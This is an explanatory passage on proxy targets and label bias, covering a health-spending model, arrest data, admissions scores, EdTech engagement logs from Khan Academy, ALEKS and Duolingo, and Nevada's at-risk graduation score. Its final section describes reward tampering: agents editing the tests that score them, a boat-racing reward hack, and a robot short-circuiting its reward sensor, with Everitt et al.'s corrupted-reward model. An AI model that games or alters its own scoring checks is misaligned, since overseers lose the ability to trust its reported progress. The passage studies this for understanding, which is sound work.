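The error on illness is 1, plus the variance of the predictions, minus twice their covariance with illness. Without access, the error is 1 + 0.0502 − 0.0717, or 0.978. With access, it is 1 + 0.1649 − 0.0244, or 1.140, so the clinic would do better to assume that every patient was equally ill, which would give an error of 1. Of the 0.162 increase, 0.115 comes from the predictions' greater variance and 0.047 from their lower covariance with illness.

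Access to care is unrelated to illness overall in this example, but it does predict illness among people with the same past spending. Take two patients who both spent one standard deviation more than average last year, one with good access (*Z* = 1) and one with poor access (*Z* = −1). The patient with poor access probably had to be sicker to run up the same bills, so her expected illness next year is 0.267, against 0.114 for the other patient. Including access data moves the spending model's scores in the wrong direction, giving her −0.293 and the healthier patient 0.446. Without that data, the model would give both of them 0.224.

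The same equations show what happens if the clinic trains the model on illness instead:

| Training target | Inputs | Error on spending | Error on illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Past spending | 0.950 | 0.978 |
| Spending | Past spending and access | 0.835 | 1.140 |
| Illness | Past spending | 0.954 | 0.974 |
| Illness | Past spending and access | 1.006 | 0.970 |

When the model is trained to predict illness, including access as an input improves its predictions slightly, as Good's theorem would suggest. The model gives access a weight of −0.076, so if two patients have the same past spending, the one with worse access gets a higher score.

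A clinic making a call list only needs to put patients in the right order, so squared error is not quite the right measure. The spending model also orders patients less well when access is one of its inputs. The correlation between its scores and illness falls from 0.16 to 0.03.

The result depends on β. If people with better access are also more ill, perhaps because ill people buy more generous insurance, access becomes a better indicator of illness. With the other values unchanged, the signs are no longer opposite once β reaches about 0.09, but access still raises the error on illness until β reaches about 0.38. The correlation with illness starts to improve earlier, at around 0.28. But in many places, people with poor access are probably more ill, which would increase the harm.

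### Arrest records and patient records

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on two datasets. One covered 25,918 cases in which police in a large US county arrested a Black or non-Hispanic white person for a felony between 2013 and 2019. The researchers trained two models to predict whether the person would be arrested again. The first used age and number of past arrests, and the second also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed area.

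Nobody knows which of these people went on to commit crimes, so the researchers simulated it. They gave each person a probability of reoffending based on age, past arrests and a number ρ, which set how living under heavy policing was associated with crime among people who were otherwise alike. The model without location was better at telling reoffenders from others when ρ was negative, but the model with location was better when ρ was sufficiently positive.

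The test shows that location could make predictions of crime better or worse given the same arrest records, so studying those records more closely would not settle the question. Because the researchers chose ρ themselves, the test can't show which is true of real predictions.

The other test used synthetic patient data that Obermeyer's team had released, where a measure closer to the true outcome was available. Both models predicted future medical costs. One used 150 inputs covering current health, past spending, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 on current health. The researchers counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic conditions in the following year.

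At every programme size, the model with 128 inputs found more of these high-need patients and selected more Black patients. Both models were trained to predict spending, so this comparison fills the gap that the earlier experiments left. A model trained on the wrong target can therefore do less harm when it has fewer inputs.

This result is tentative for several reasons. The synthetic data may not preserve all the relationships between 150 inputs. The researchers removed past spending and the demographic inputs together, so the comparison does not show which of them made the decisions worse. Unlike the commercial algorithm, the larger model used race. The measure of need was a count of recorded conditions, which probably favoured a model that used only health records.

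### Choosing inputs without knowing the true outcome

The sign rule is hard to apply. The clinic can calculate how access relates to spending among patients with the same past spending, because it has all three numbers. But it can't calculate how access relates to illness without a good record of illness, and if it had one, it could use illness as the target instead.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small group. A few hundred thorough examinations might be too few to train a model, but enough to compare a model that has the extra input with one that does not. If that isn't possible, a developer can simulate the true outcome under a range of assumptions, as the researchers did with crime, and see whether the answer changes. A developer can also consider how the records were produced. The researchers advise particular caution with inputs that have no direct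 connection to the risk, since these are unlikely to help much and may do harm.

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026) point out that the theorem gives no method for deciding what to drop. They propose instead including only what experts consider relevant. To test this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, they treated the admissions officers' scores as the true scores and created biased ones by adding points for men and subtracting points for women. They then trained models to predict the biased scores.

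One set of inputs was about 1,000 numbers that a general-purpose language model produced from each application's text. The other was a list of 396 measures, such as calculus grades or the strength of a recommendation, which the researchers had drawn up with the admissions staff. Models that used the language model's numbers, with or without the list, predicted the biased scores better than a model that used only the list, but the list-only model predicted the original scores best. With the largest bias, a model that used the language model's numbers to admit the top 20% of applicants let in almost no women, while the share of women admitted by the list-only model stayed stable.

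Removing names, pronouns and other signs of gender from the applications did not solve the problem. A model could still tell which of two redacted applications came from a man and which from a woman 81% of the time, when one of each was picked at random. A clinic that stops giving its agent patients' insurance type may have similar trouble if their messages and missed appointments largely reveal it.

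The test favoured the list, because staff at the same programme helped to write it and also gave the scores that were treated as the truth. The bias was also artificial and depended only on gender. Even a well-chosen list does not remove all label bias. For example, if women do more public service, a model trained on biased scores could give public service too little weight.

In one case in the same study, extra inputs reduced bias. When the researchers added no bias to the scores, the model based on general-purpose numbers rated an application 0.67 points lower, on average, if they edited it to look like a man's. This was probably because the numbers left out something relevant that was correlated with gender, so the model used gender instead. When the researchers added the 396 measures, the difference disappeared.

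In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) found something similar in medicine. They studied a model that predicts colorectal cancer risk partly from recorded family history, and the quality of those records differed by race. Adding race as an input improved the model's predictions and raised the share of Black participants in the high-risk group, presumably because the model could then allow for the difference in the records. The model's target was the cancer itself, not spending on it. A clinic that had left race out as a precaution would have missed more of the people at risk.

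## Do engagement logs show whether students are learning?

Schools want students to learn, but their software mostly records activity. This automatic record, called engagement telemetry, includes logins, time on task, clicks and completed lessons. An app for practising English might log each video a student opens, each passage she reads and each answer she gives or changes, along with the time.

Engagement logs are popular because they cost almost nothing, are available immediately and cover every student who logs in. Evidence of learning comes later and less often. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a Tennessee school district where students take a maths benchmark test three times a year and a state test once, while practice software logs their activity every week. A teacher relying on the tests alone might not find out until January that a student had been struggling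 since October.

Engagement logs don't directly show whether students are learning, because a student can practise for hours without improving, or learn a method in ten minutes and stop. Logs could still predict learning if students with certain habits tend to do better later. Even then, the activity may not cause the learning, so getting students to do more of it might not help. Motivated students, for example, may practise more and also score higher even if the practice does nothing for them.

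### Study habits and later accuracy

In *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery*, Lyu, Li and Yang (2026) tested whether study habits predict later performance. They used EdNet, a public dataset from an app that prepares people for the TOEIC English test. From about 298,000 users, they randomly sampled 5,000 who had answered at least 50 questions.

Lyu and colleagues described each learner with nine numbers, such as the share of actions that were videos and how often the learner studied before answering. A clustering algorithm sorted similar learners into five groups. One group leaned towards reading, one towards video and one towards revising answers, while another went straight to the problems. The fifth group, 65% of learners, was close to average. When Lyu and colleagues reran the algorithm on random subsets of learners, it sorted people almost identically.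 They point out that many studies stop there and assume that such clear groups must matter for learning.

To test whether the groups predict later outcomes, the researchers formed new groups using only the first half of the questions each learner had answered, then measured outcomes in the second half. Without this split, the test would have been partly circular. Suppose a learner loses interest in her last month and clicks through questions at random. If the researchers had used her whole log, those answers would have affected both her group and her outcome, so her group would have seemed to predict a slump that it partly reflected.

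Each learner's log was split in half by number of questions, not by date, because people start and stop at different times and some practise far more than others. Each half therefore covered the same share of a learner's experience, but the second half could still contain ten answers for one person and a thousand for another.

Grouping learners by their early habits accounted for about 10.6% of the variation in whether they stayed active across later sessions (eta squared, η² = 0.106) and 2.1% of the variation in whether they completed later items (η² = 0.021). It accounted for 0.3% of the variation in accuracy on each learner's last 20 first attempts without help (η² = 0.003), which was too little to distinguish from chance. Early habits therefore helped somewhat to predict who would keep practising, but were nearly useless for predicting who would answer correctly.

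The amount of practice was no better a guide. When Lyu and colleagues grouped learners by how many answers, actions and sessions they had logged, the groups accounted for only 0.1% of the variation in accuracy. Groups based on a model trained on right and wrong answers accounted for 1.7%, which is still very little. This comparison was a descriptive check, without the strict split between early and late data. But the result fits the obvious explanation that a record of correct answers contains more information about knowledge than a record of videos watched.

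The sample limits what we can conclude, because only about 15% of the app's users had answered 50 questions. If people who gave up after ten questions learned less than those who continued, engagement would correlate with learning across all users, but this sample would not show it. About two fifths of the sample also had too few unassisted answers for an accuracy score. Accuracy on the app's own questions measures what people know at the end, not how much they have learned. A beginner who improved a lot could have the same score as an advanced student who did not improve.

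### When word problems became quicker

Time spent and correct answers seem like better evidence of learning than a preference for videos, but their relationship to learning can change. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* on ALEKS, a maths platform from the publisher McGraw Hill that more than four million students use each year.

Researchers compared the time students spent on two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but it is harder to hand over a problem that requires reading a graph and manipulating it on the screen. If students were using chatbots, their times on word problems should have fallen relative to their times on graph problems after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

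The researchers had 3.2 million learning interactions from 2015 to 2025. For each topic *j* and quarter *q*, they calculated the average logarithm of the time students spent, and fitted the equation

average log time = δ(*j*) + τ(*q*) + β × *W*(*j*) × *T*(*q*)

Here δ allows for lasting differences between topics, and τ allows for anything that affected all topics in the same quarter. *W* is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, and *T* counts the quarters since ChatGPT's release. β therefore measures how much the gap between the times for word problems and graph problems changed each quarter.

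For college students, β was −0.0284, a relative fall of 2.8% per quarter, or 26.9% over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among fifth-graders (about ten years old). Times on graph problems stayed stable.

Faster work doesn't necessarily mean less learning, because students might have become better at word problems. To check, the researchers looked at 12.2 million response times from an ALEKS placement test, which students take either under supervision (proctored) or on their own. Times on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems on unsupervised tests, but did not fall on supervised ones. If students had become quicker at solving word problems, their times should have fallen on supervised tests too.

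The researchers then looked at whether students got the answers right. The placement test adapts to each student, so they used only the one question in 30 that is random. In 6,698 supervised answers, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. If 60% of students would otherwise have answered a question correctly, about 53% would after this fall. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which would raise the same 60% to about 74%. Someone who saw only the unsupervised results would have thought that students were improving.

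The evidence about study time is much stronger than the evidence about learning. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in odds runs from 2% to 44%. The practice data and the test data come from different populations, so Rismanchian and colleagues could not follow individual students from hurried practice to a wrong answer. They also did not observe anyone using AI. They inferred AI use from the overall pattern, and argue that no other explanation they can identify fits all the results.

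However, the results might have two separate causes. Chatbots would raise scores on unsupervised tests whether or not students' knowledge had changed, and supervised scores on word problems could have fallen for another reason, such as weaker reading. A randomised experiment that the researchers cite gives their account some support. High-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, although a finding that students on its platform are learning less is unlikely to be good publicity for the company.

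ALEKS did not add AI tutoring or AI-generated hints during this period, so a change in the software is an unlikely explanation. If the researchers are right, a quick correct answer became weaker evidence of understanding because students' habits changed.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that half of all students understand a certain kind of word problem. They answer it quickly and correctly 60% of the time, while the other half manage this only 5% of the time, by guessing. The probability that a student with a quick correct answer understands the problem is

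0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) = 92%

Now suppose that 30% of the students in each half start using a chatbot, which always gives them a quick correct answer. The two rates become 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.72 and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335, so the probability falls to

0.72 / (0.72 + 0.335) = 68%

A developer who checked the log against exam results in 2019 could therefore have had good reason to trust it then, but much less by 2025. In the health algorithm, by contrast, spending understated Black patients' needs from the start. Software that uses quick correct answers to decide what to teach next may now move some students on too early. The random, supervised questions are useful as audit data because they can reveal a change that the ordinary log does not show.

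### The "5 percent problem"

Software companies often report that students who practise more get higher scores. Laurence Holt questioned these reports in *The 5 Percent Problem*, a 2024 article in Education Next. One of his examples was Khan Academy, a non-profit that makes maths practice software. It had reported a gain of 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, for students who used its program for at least the recommended 30 minutes a week. But only 4.7% of students had used it that much.

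If hardly any students use a program enough, it cannot do much for the average student, even if it works. The few who do use it enough may also be unusually motivated, and might have learned just as much with pencil and paper.

In *The solution for the ‘other 95 percent’ to learn math*, Horn (2024) accepted Holt's figures and called them "depressing". According to Education Next's *The Practice Problem*, the company behind i-Ready, another program that Holt discussed, reported higher figures, with about 60% of students in the early grades and 40% in middle school practising for the recommended time. These figures suggest that low use is less universal, but they do not address the concern about motivation.

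*Computer-assisted learning in the real world*, published in January 2026 by researchers from the University of Toronto, Stanford and Khan Academy, followed more than 200,000 students over three years. In *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*, Yamkovenko explains how he and his co-authors tried to separate the effect of practice from the kind of student who practises. They used the average practice minutes of the rest of a student's class instead of her own minutes, because that average depends much less on her motivation. They also compared classes taught by the same teacher in different years, so that lasting differences between teachers would not affect the result.

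Classes that practised for 6.6 hours a year, or about 11 minutes a week, gained 0.031 standard deviations compared with no practice. The projected gain at the recommended 30 minutes a week was 0.085, about a third of the 0.26 that Khan Academy had reported for students who met the same recommendation. The two studies differ in other ways, but much of the earlier figure probably reflected existing differences between the students who practised most and the others.

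The results also suggest that students who practise less than the recommended amount still benefit. The gains rose roughly in proportion to practice time. Emma Brunskill, one of the authors, says in Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* that she had expected practice to have no effect below some minimum.

The study was not a randomised trial, so a teacher could have introduced more practice in the same year as some other improvement. The researchers found no link between changes in maths practice and changes in reading scores, which makes a general improvement in teaching a less likely explanation but does not rule out better maths teaching. Khan Academy also had an interest in the result. Two of the authors work there, and Brunskill serves on its research advisory board.

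Oreopoulos and Low provide stronger evidence about cause and effect. In 18 Tennessee middle schools, they randomly chose which grades would use Khan Academy and an AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their existing remedial maths sessions. Students in those grades practised for about 30 minutes a week on average, so use need not be low when a school sets aside time. Their scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year more than those of the other grades, and by about 0.08 more in the second year. Most of the schools used other practice software in the comparison grades, so the trial does not measure the benefit over no software.

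Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, argues in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* for a higher figure from the same trial, 0.14, because the average includes many students who had left the remedial sessions and no longer received the program. He describes 0.14 as the gain among students who stayed for the whole second year. But Oreopoulos and Low calculated it by scaling up the average effect to allow for the time that students spent outside the sessions. They did not compare the students who stayed, which could have been misleading because students left when their scores improved. Their method assumes that the program helps students only while they are in the sessions. If some of the benefit lasts after they leave, the true figure would be lower.

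The range of 0.06 to 0.08 is more relevant to a district deciding whether to buy the software, because some of its students will also leave the sessions.

### Minutes, messages and skills

Even if practice helps on average, the time a student logs can be a poor guide to how that student is doing. A parent told Education Next that homework on one platform could take 20 minutes for a child who was good at it and three hours for one who was not, because wrong answers led to more questions. More time could mean that a student was working hard or that he was stuck.

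Counts of use can also make a tool seem more important than it is. In Tennessee, 96% of the students in the usage analysis sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median student contacted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low think the practice itself probably explains most of the gain in scores, but a school that looked only at the 96% might attribute the gain to AI tutoring.

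*Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, reports two randomised trials that tested whether more engagement would lead to more learning. Young children used an AI reading program either alone or with a human tutor, who encouraged them to use it but did not teach them directly. The tutors raised engagement by 71% to 80%, but reading scores did not improve. This is weak evidence against the program, because the children barely used it. K-12 Dive reports that average use was about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, and that the tutors added about one minute and four minutes respectively. The provider recommended 30, so the increase may have been too small to affect reading scores, even though it was large in percentage terms.

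More detailed logs may come closer to measuring learning. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined whether programming students changed their code in response to an AI tutor's feedback, and whether they did so correctly. Students' ratings of the feedback were more closely associated with these measures than with an assessment of its teaching quality. But the paper does not claim that a high rating means a student learned.

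The best-supported alternative to minutes is the number of skills a student has mastered, which the software estimates from correct answers. Brunskill recommends that teachers focus on this progress instead of time. In the study she worked on, stronger students gained more from the program overall, but the difference was smaller when the researchers measured use by skills mastered.

The Tennessee data show a similar pattern. Among students with the same earlier score, each additional skill mastered per week was associated with a test score 0.015 standard deviations higher. Once the researchers accounted for skills mastered, neither minutes nor messages to the AI tutor predicted any further difference in scores. This is a correlation, since nobody randomly assigned students to master more skills. A student who learns quickly will master more skills and also do better on the test, so part of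 the correlation may arise because both measure the same ability.

The number of skills mastered may also become less informative once students have a reason to raise it. Jonathan Regino, who supervises maths teaching in a Pennsylvania district, told Education Next that students there noticed that the questions repeated in IXL, a practice program. They took screenshots, rushed through once, and then went through again to score 100% and collect their points. Someone looking only at their scores could not have told them apart from students who had learned the material.

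## What happens when a teaching system acts on the data it is given?

Engagement logs are weak evidence of learning, but how much that matters depends on how a system uses them. Duolingo, the language app, rewarded an algorithm when a learner completed a lesson after a reminder. Khan Academy gave its AI tutor a student's practice record to use in making decisions. Nevada gives schools extra money for certain students, whom it selects using a prediction of whether they will graduate.

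### Duolingo's reminders

Duolingo reminds learners to practise each day with messages its staff wrote in advance. It used to pick the messages at random. In 2020 its engineers described a replacement, a bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly from the same options and gradually learns which work best. Duolingo compares it to a gambler in a room full of slot machines who tries many of them, tracks how often each pays out, and starts to favour the best. The messages correspond to the slot machines, and a completed lesson corresponds to the payout, or reward signal.

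The engineers began with the results of about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. They compared each message only with others sent to the same type of learner, because some messages go only to certain learners, and people with a long streak of daily practice tend to complete a lesson whatever the message is. Suppose that 80% of long-streak learners complete a lesson after message A, against 79% after other messages. Among people who have nearly given up, 12% complete one after message B, against 10% after others. Simply counting how often a lesson followed each message would put A far ahead, even though A raises the completion rate by one percentage point and B raises it by two.

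They also found that messages lost their effect with repetition, whereas an ordinary bandit finds the best option and keeps using it. They corrected for this by lowering a message's score if the learner had seen it recently. In simplified form,

score = advantage over other messages − penalty × 2^(−*d*/*h*)

where *d* is the number of days since the learner last saw the message, and *h* is the number of days it takes for the penalty to halve. Duolingo based the spacing on the forgetting curve that it uses to measure how well people remember words.

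The engineers' 2020 conference paper reported a 0.5% increase in daily users and a 2% increase in new-user retention. These small increases amounted to tens of thousands of new learners returning to their lessons.

The reported gains do not show whether anyone learned more of a language. The algorithm received the same reward for an easy lesson as for a hard one. Extra practice may well have helped, as it did in the studies of Khan Academy's maths software, but the engineers would have needed a language test to find out.

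Such a test would have given slow and unreliable rewards to a system that sends millions of reminders a day. *Reinforcement Learning for Education* (Singla, Rafferty and colleagues, 2021) lists delayed and noisy outcome measures as one of the field's main difficulties. It also describes bandit algorithms that choose between versions of a lesson or an explanation and use the student's learning outcome as the reward. Using learning outcomes this way is easier when a test can follow soon after the teaching.

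The algorithm also had few ways to do harm, because it could only choose among messages that people had written and tested. An agent that wrote its own messages could have brought learners back in ways that the staff would have rejected.

Duolingo may no longer use the 2020 algorithm, but it still judges itself largely by how many people use the app. *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Sanders, 2026) reports that the company had 29% more daily users in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said that it runs hundreds of A/B tests a week, which compare versions of the app on different groups of users, and that these have mainly improved retention. Employees now have much the same incentive as the algorithm had, because the company set aside $11.4 million for a staff bonus that depends on reaching a target for daily users (24/7 Wall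 St., *Duolingo Q3 2026*, 2026).

The company does say it wants to teach better. In a February 2026 letter to shareholders, in Duolingo's *Form 8-K/A* (2026), von Ahn promised more speaking practice and more advanced courses. He also said the company would give up more than $50 million in bookings by showing free users fewer advertisements and prompts to subscribe. Pulse 2.0 (2026) reports that the company tests for improvements in learning outcomes as well as in retention and revenue. But the letter's main target is 100 million daily users in 2028, and its headline figures cover users, subscribers and money, not how much people have learned.

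### How Khan Academy ranks its measures

Khan Academy has published an order of priority for the measures it uses to improve Khanmigo, its AI tutor. Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* that staff test a change on some conversations for one or two weeks and launch it if the measures improve. Staff do not train the tutor directly on these measures, but they use them to help choose which version students get, so a bad measure could still lead to bad tutoring.

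In exercises, which are short sets of practice questions, the primary measure is next-item correctness, or how often a student who has used the tutor gets the next question right without asking for more help. When students bring their own problems to the tutor, there may be no next question, so the primary measure is cognitive engagement, meaning that the student explains, reasons or tries a step instead of just asking for the answer. A language model classifies the students' messages, with a false positive rate of 8% and a false negative rate of 17% compared with human experts.

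The secondary measures include the number of turns in a conversation, speed, mathematical errors and how often the tutor gives away the answer. The staff will accept a slightly worse result on these to get a better result on a primary measure.

This ranking can change the conclusion drawn from an experiment. In one trial, Khan Academy switched the program that checks students' maths from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model. Next-item correctness rose by 3.41%, with an equally large margin of error, and cognitive engagement rose by 19.29%, but the number of turns fell by 3.54%. A company that ranked turns first would have rejected the new model.

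Next-item correctness does not show whether a student will remember the method next month, because the next question tests the same skill only a few minutes later. The measure also leaves out anyone who asks for help again. Suppose that 100 students try the next question alone and 60 get it right. A change to the tutor then leads 20 of the weakest students to ask for help instead. Only 4 of them would have answered correctly, so the score rises from 60% to 56 out of 80, or 70%, although nobody has learned more.

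The program that checks students' maths had also been sending the tutor advice on how to respond. In another trial, researchers cut back this advice so that the program focused on the student's steps and any errors. The tutor then gave away the final answer 85.5% less often and began its replies faster. Conversations had 7.66% more turns, but cognitive engagement fell by 18.09%.

Udeshi and colleagues think the advice had been distracting the tutor from its main instructions. If so, giving the tutor less to read made it follow those instructions better. The researchers suggest that engagement fell because students who no longer got the answer kept asking for it, which would also explain the extra turns. They base this on observation and did not test it separately. They report no significant change in next-item correctness, so the trial does not show whether withholding answers helped students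 learn. After a change of this kind, some students soon find new ways to get the answer from the tutor, and Khan Academy eventually loses part of the improvement.

### Telling the tutor what a student knows

Khan Academy also tested whether the tutor would teach better if it had more information about each student. In the first of three experiments, the tutor received an estimate of the student's mastery of the current skill. The scale has five levels, from "unfamiliar" to "mastered". For example, a student who gets at least 70% of the practice questions right becomes "familiar" with the skill, and one who gets them all right becomes "proficient". The tutor also received an explanation of the scale, and its only new instruction was to tailor its tutoring style.

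In another experiment, the tutor received the student's level in each prerequisite skill, along with new instructions to suggest reviewing weak skills and to provide a worked example. When a student asked for help with two-digit multiplication, the ordinary tutor began by asking for 30 times 40. The new version suggested a review and worked through 23 times 14 before returning to the question.

In the remaining experiment, the tutor received the student's history on the current exercise. This included each question from the past hour, with the time and whether the answer was right, and the number of earlier right and wrong answers. The tutor could again decide how to use the information.

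The table shows the changes that Udeshi and colleagues report, with 95% margins of error. A dash means that they list no significant change.

| Information added | Answers given away | Next-item correctness | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery of the current skill | −55.2% ± 7.4% | – | +2.8% ± 1.7% |
| Mastery of prerequisites, with new instructions | – | +2.7% ± 2.5% | – |
| History on the exercise | – | +3.4% ± 3.8% | +2.5% ± 2.7% |

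The mastery estimate clearly affected what the tutor did, even though Khan Academy had not told it how to respond to each level. The tutor gave away far fewer answers, and the reading level of its language fell by 5.6%. But these averages don't show that it adapted to individual students. A tutor that used simpler language with everyone, including those who had mastered the skill, could produce the same result. Separate figures for each mastery level would help settle this.

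The evidence that the extra information helped students learn is weaker. Students answered the next item correctly slightly more often when the tutor had information about prerequisites, but the tutor's instructions changed at the same time. A worked example might have helped just as much without any information about the student. Khan Academy could test this by giving the same instructions to a tutor without the mastery data.

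The experiment with exercise history is closer to a true ablation test, because the tutor's instructions hardly changed. The paper lists both results as significant, but both margins of error include zero. For next-item correctness, the margin runs from a fall of about 0.4% to a rise of about 7.2%. The history may be useful, but this trial doesn't rule out that it has no effect.

Khan Academy ran more than 40 experiments in the five months before the paper, which describes some of those with the clearest effects. If 40 changes had no effect, about two would still produce a statistically significant result on any one measure by chance, so small effects that barely reach significance deserve some suspicion. Most of the trials also assigned a version of the tutor to each conversation rather than to each student, so the same student could get the extra information one day and not the next. These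 trials cannot show what would happen to a student whose tutor had that information for a whole year.

The programme looks more successful as a whole than in any one of these results. Udeshi and colleagues, who all work at Khan Academy, report cumulative improvements of 10% in next-item correctness and 14% in cognitive engagement.

### Nevada's graduation score

Nevada's funding formula uses data about students to divide money between schools. Schools get extra money for students the state considers at risk, which used to mean those whose family income qualified them for free or reduced-price school lunches. A 2023 law redefined at-risk students as the fifth of students "most in need of additional services and assistance to graduate".

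*Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the state identifies that fifth. Infinite Campus, whose software holds the state's student records, uses machine learning to predict whether each student will graduate on time. The model uses about 70 pieces of information, covering schoolwork, attendance, behaviour, home life and economic stability, and bases its predictions on what happened to similar students in earlier years. On or around 1 October, the state finds the score that separates the lowest fifth from the rest. Scores run from 50 to 150, and the cut-off was 72, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada's new education funding formula 'a huge stride' but funding needs persist*.

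Students who already bring in money as English learners or through special education do not count a second time. This is why the number of funded students is smaller than a fifth of the total:

| School year | Measure | Funded students | Total at-risk money | Per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Free or reduced-price lunch | 271,618 | $66.9 million | $246 |
| 2023–24 | Graduation score | 63,049 | $197.8 million | $3,138 |
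| 2024–25 | Graduation score | 60,727 | $200.1 million | $3,294 |

The number of funded students fell by 77%, while total funding almost tripled. Most of the increase went to Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. Its funding rose from $51.8 million to $165.3 million in the first year. But Churchill County's funding fell from about $637,000 to $555,000, and that of Doral Academy, a charter school group, fell from $312,000 to $116,000.

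The case for the new measure is that it concentrates limited money on fewer students. About 82% of Nevada's students qualify for free or reduced-price lunches, so lunch eligibility hardly distinguishes between them. If the state had spread the $197.8 million over everyone funded under the old definition, it would have come to about $728 each. Tanner and colleagues at WestEd, which did the analysis for the state education department, argue that a broad category treats all its members as equally needy. A score can identify a child in foster care who is also struggling at school.

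Tanner and colleagues found that 96% of the students labelled at risk also qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. Their test results were also lower, with 70% at the lowest level in maths compared with 32% of other students. The score labelled 46% of Black students, 23% of Hispanic students and 9% of White students as at risk.

These comparisons make the score plausible, but they do not test its accuracy. Academic performance is one of its inputs, so we should expect some relationship with test results. The argument for better targeting rests on an explicit assumption that the algorithm is accurate. The state could check this by comparing scores with later graduation records. It could also check whether Black and White students with the same score graduate at the same rate, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared illness in Black and White patients with the same score. In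 Nevada, a group's schools would get more money if the score overestimated the group's risk and less if it underestimated it.

### When a student's score improves

An obvious complaint about this system is that students who improve lose their support. Of the 63,047 students who qualified for at-risk funding in 2022–23, 47% no longer qualified the following year. Some had left the state's public schools or moved into another funding category, but 16,984, or 27% of the original group, lost eligibility because their scores changed. WestEd's *Nevada's At-risk Indicator* (2025), a presentation to the state's school funding commission, reports that these students' scores had risen.

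A student whose score has risen may still need help. Someone whose attendance was poor because of one bad year will often do better the next year anyway. Another student may have improved because of the extra support and could slip back without it. Training the model on students who received help creates a related problem. If the help works, more of them will graduate, and the model may then rate similar students as low-risk.

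The change of status does not immediately affect individual students, because the state bases each year's funding on the previous October's count. The money also goes to school districts, which decide how to use it. A student may therefore keep the same tutor after rising above the cut-off, or never get one after falling below it.

Districts have a more direct problem because they have to plan their budgets. In Washoe County, which includes Reno, the number of students classed as at-risk fell by 36% in a year. Tanner and colleagues compared this with a measure based on families' participation in public assistance programmes, under which the number would have fallen by only 7%. Across the state, 12% of students would have lost at-risk status because of a change in eligibility under that measure, compared with 27% under the graduation score.

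Schools also complained that they could not see how the score worked. The Nevada Independent reports that some principals did not know which factors it included, so they might have been entering incomplete data. Anna Colquitt of the Guinn Center, a policy research group that evaluated the formula, said that without knowing each factor's weight, school leaders could not easily tell what help an at-risk student needed. A low score could come mainly from absences or failed classes, which call for different responses.

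However, publishing the weights would make it easier for schools to influence the result, because they would know exactly which records mattered most. They have a financial incentive to do so, since a school receives about $3,294 less if a student's recorded attendance or behaviour improves enough to move the score above the cut-off.

Even an accurate prediction of who will fail to graduate would not identify who would benefit most from the money, just as the most expensive patient may gain little from a nurse's call. WestEd's analysis of Nevada's lowest-rated schools offers tentative evidence of this. It compared schools on either side of the threshold for the lowest rating, which brings extra support. In Clark County, that support raised maths scores by 0.33 standard deviations for all students but by 0.20 for those at risk. The estimate for at-risk students is imprecise, and the analysis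 concerns support for low-rated schools, not the at-risk money.

Nevada was still using the score in November 2025, when WestEd presented these results. WestEd told the commission that there was a trade-off between targeting students precisely and giving districts stable funding, and that a smaller group of funded students was likely to make funding less predictable. It also proposed studying whether the funding formula improves results for the students it identifies.

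## What happens when an agent can see or affect the signal that scores it?

Duolingo's reminder algorithm could not edit the record of who had completed a lesson. Agents that write code or manage files often have more access, and may be able to read or change the file that contains the tests used to score them.

Researchers call it reward tampering when an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) calls the results illusory gains, because the score rises without progress on the underlying objective. The health algorithm had a different fault, because its target was wrong but it could not alter anyone's bills.

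### Observed and true rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses one model for badly designed rewards and broken reward sensors, because in both cases the agent observes a high reward when the true one is low. In one example of a badly designed reward, an agent in a boat-racing game found that it could score highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, and it lost every race. In an example of a broken sensor, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

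The model starts from the usual description of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward between 0 and 1 for each state. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function *C*. If *R*(*s*) is the true reward in state *s*, the agent observes

*R*′(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*R*(*s*))

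*C* might change nothing in most states, but in the shower it turns every true reward into 1. This is harder to deal with than random noise, which averages out if the agent returns to the same state often enough, because the agent sees the same wrong reward every time it returns to the shower.

To measure how badly an agent does, the researchers use regret, which is the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knew the truth from the start. They consider a whole class of possible worlds, 𝓜, and take a policy's regret in whichever world is worst for it. Their impossibility result is that for every policy π,

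Reg(𝓜, π) ≥ ½ × max over π* of Reg(𝓜, π*)

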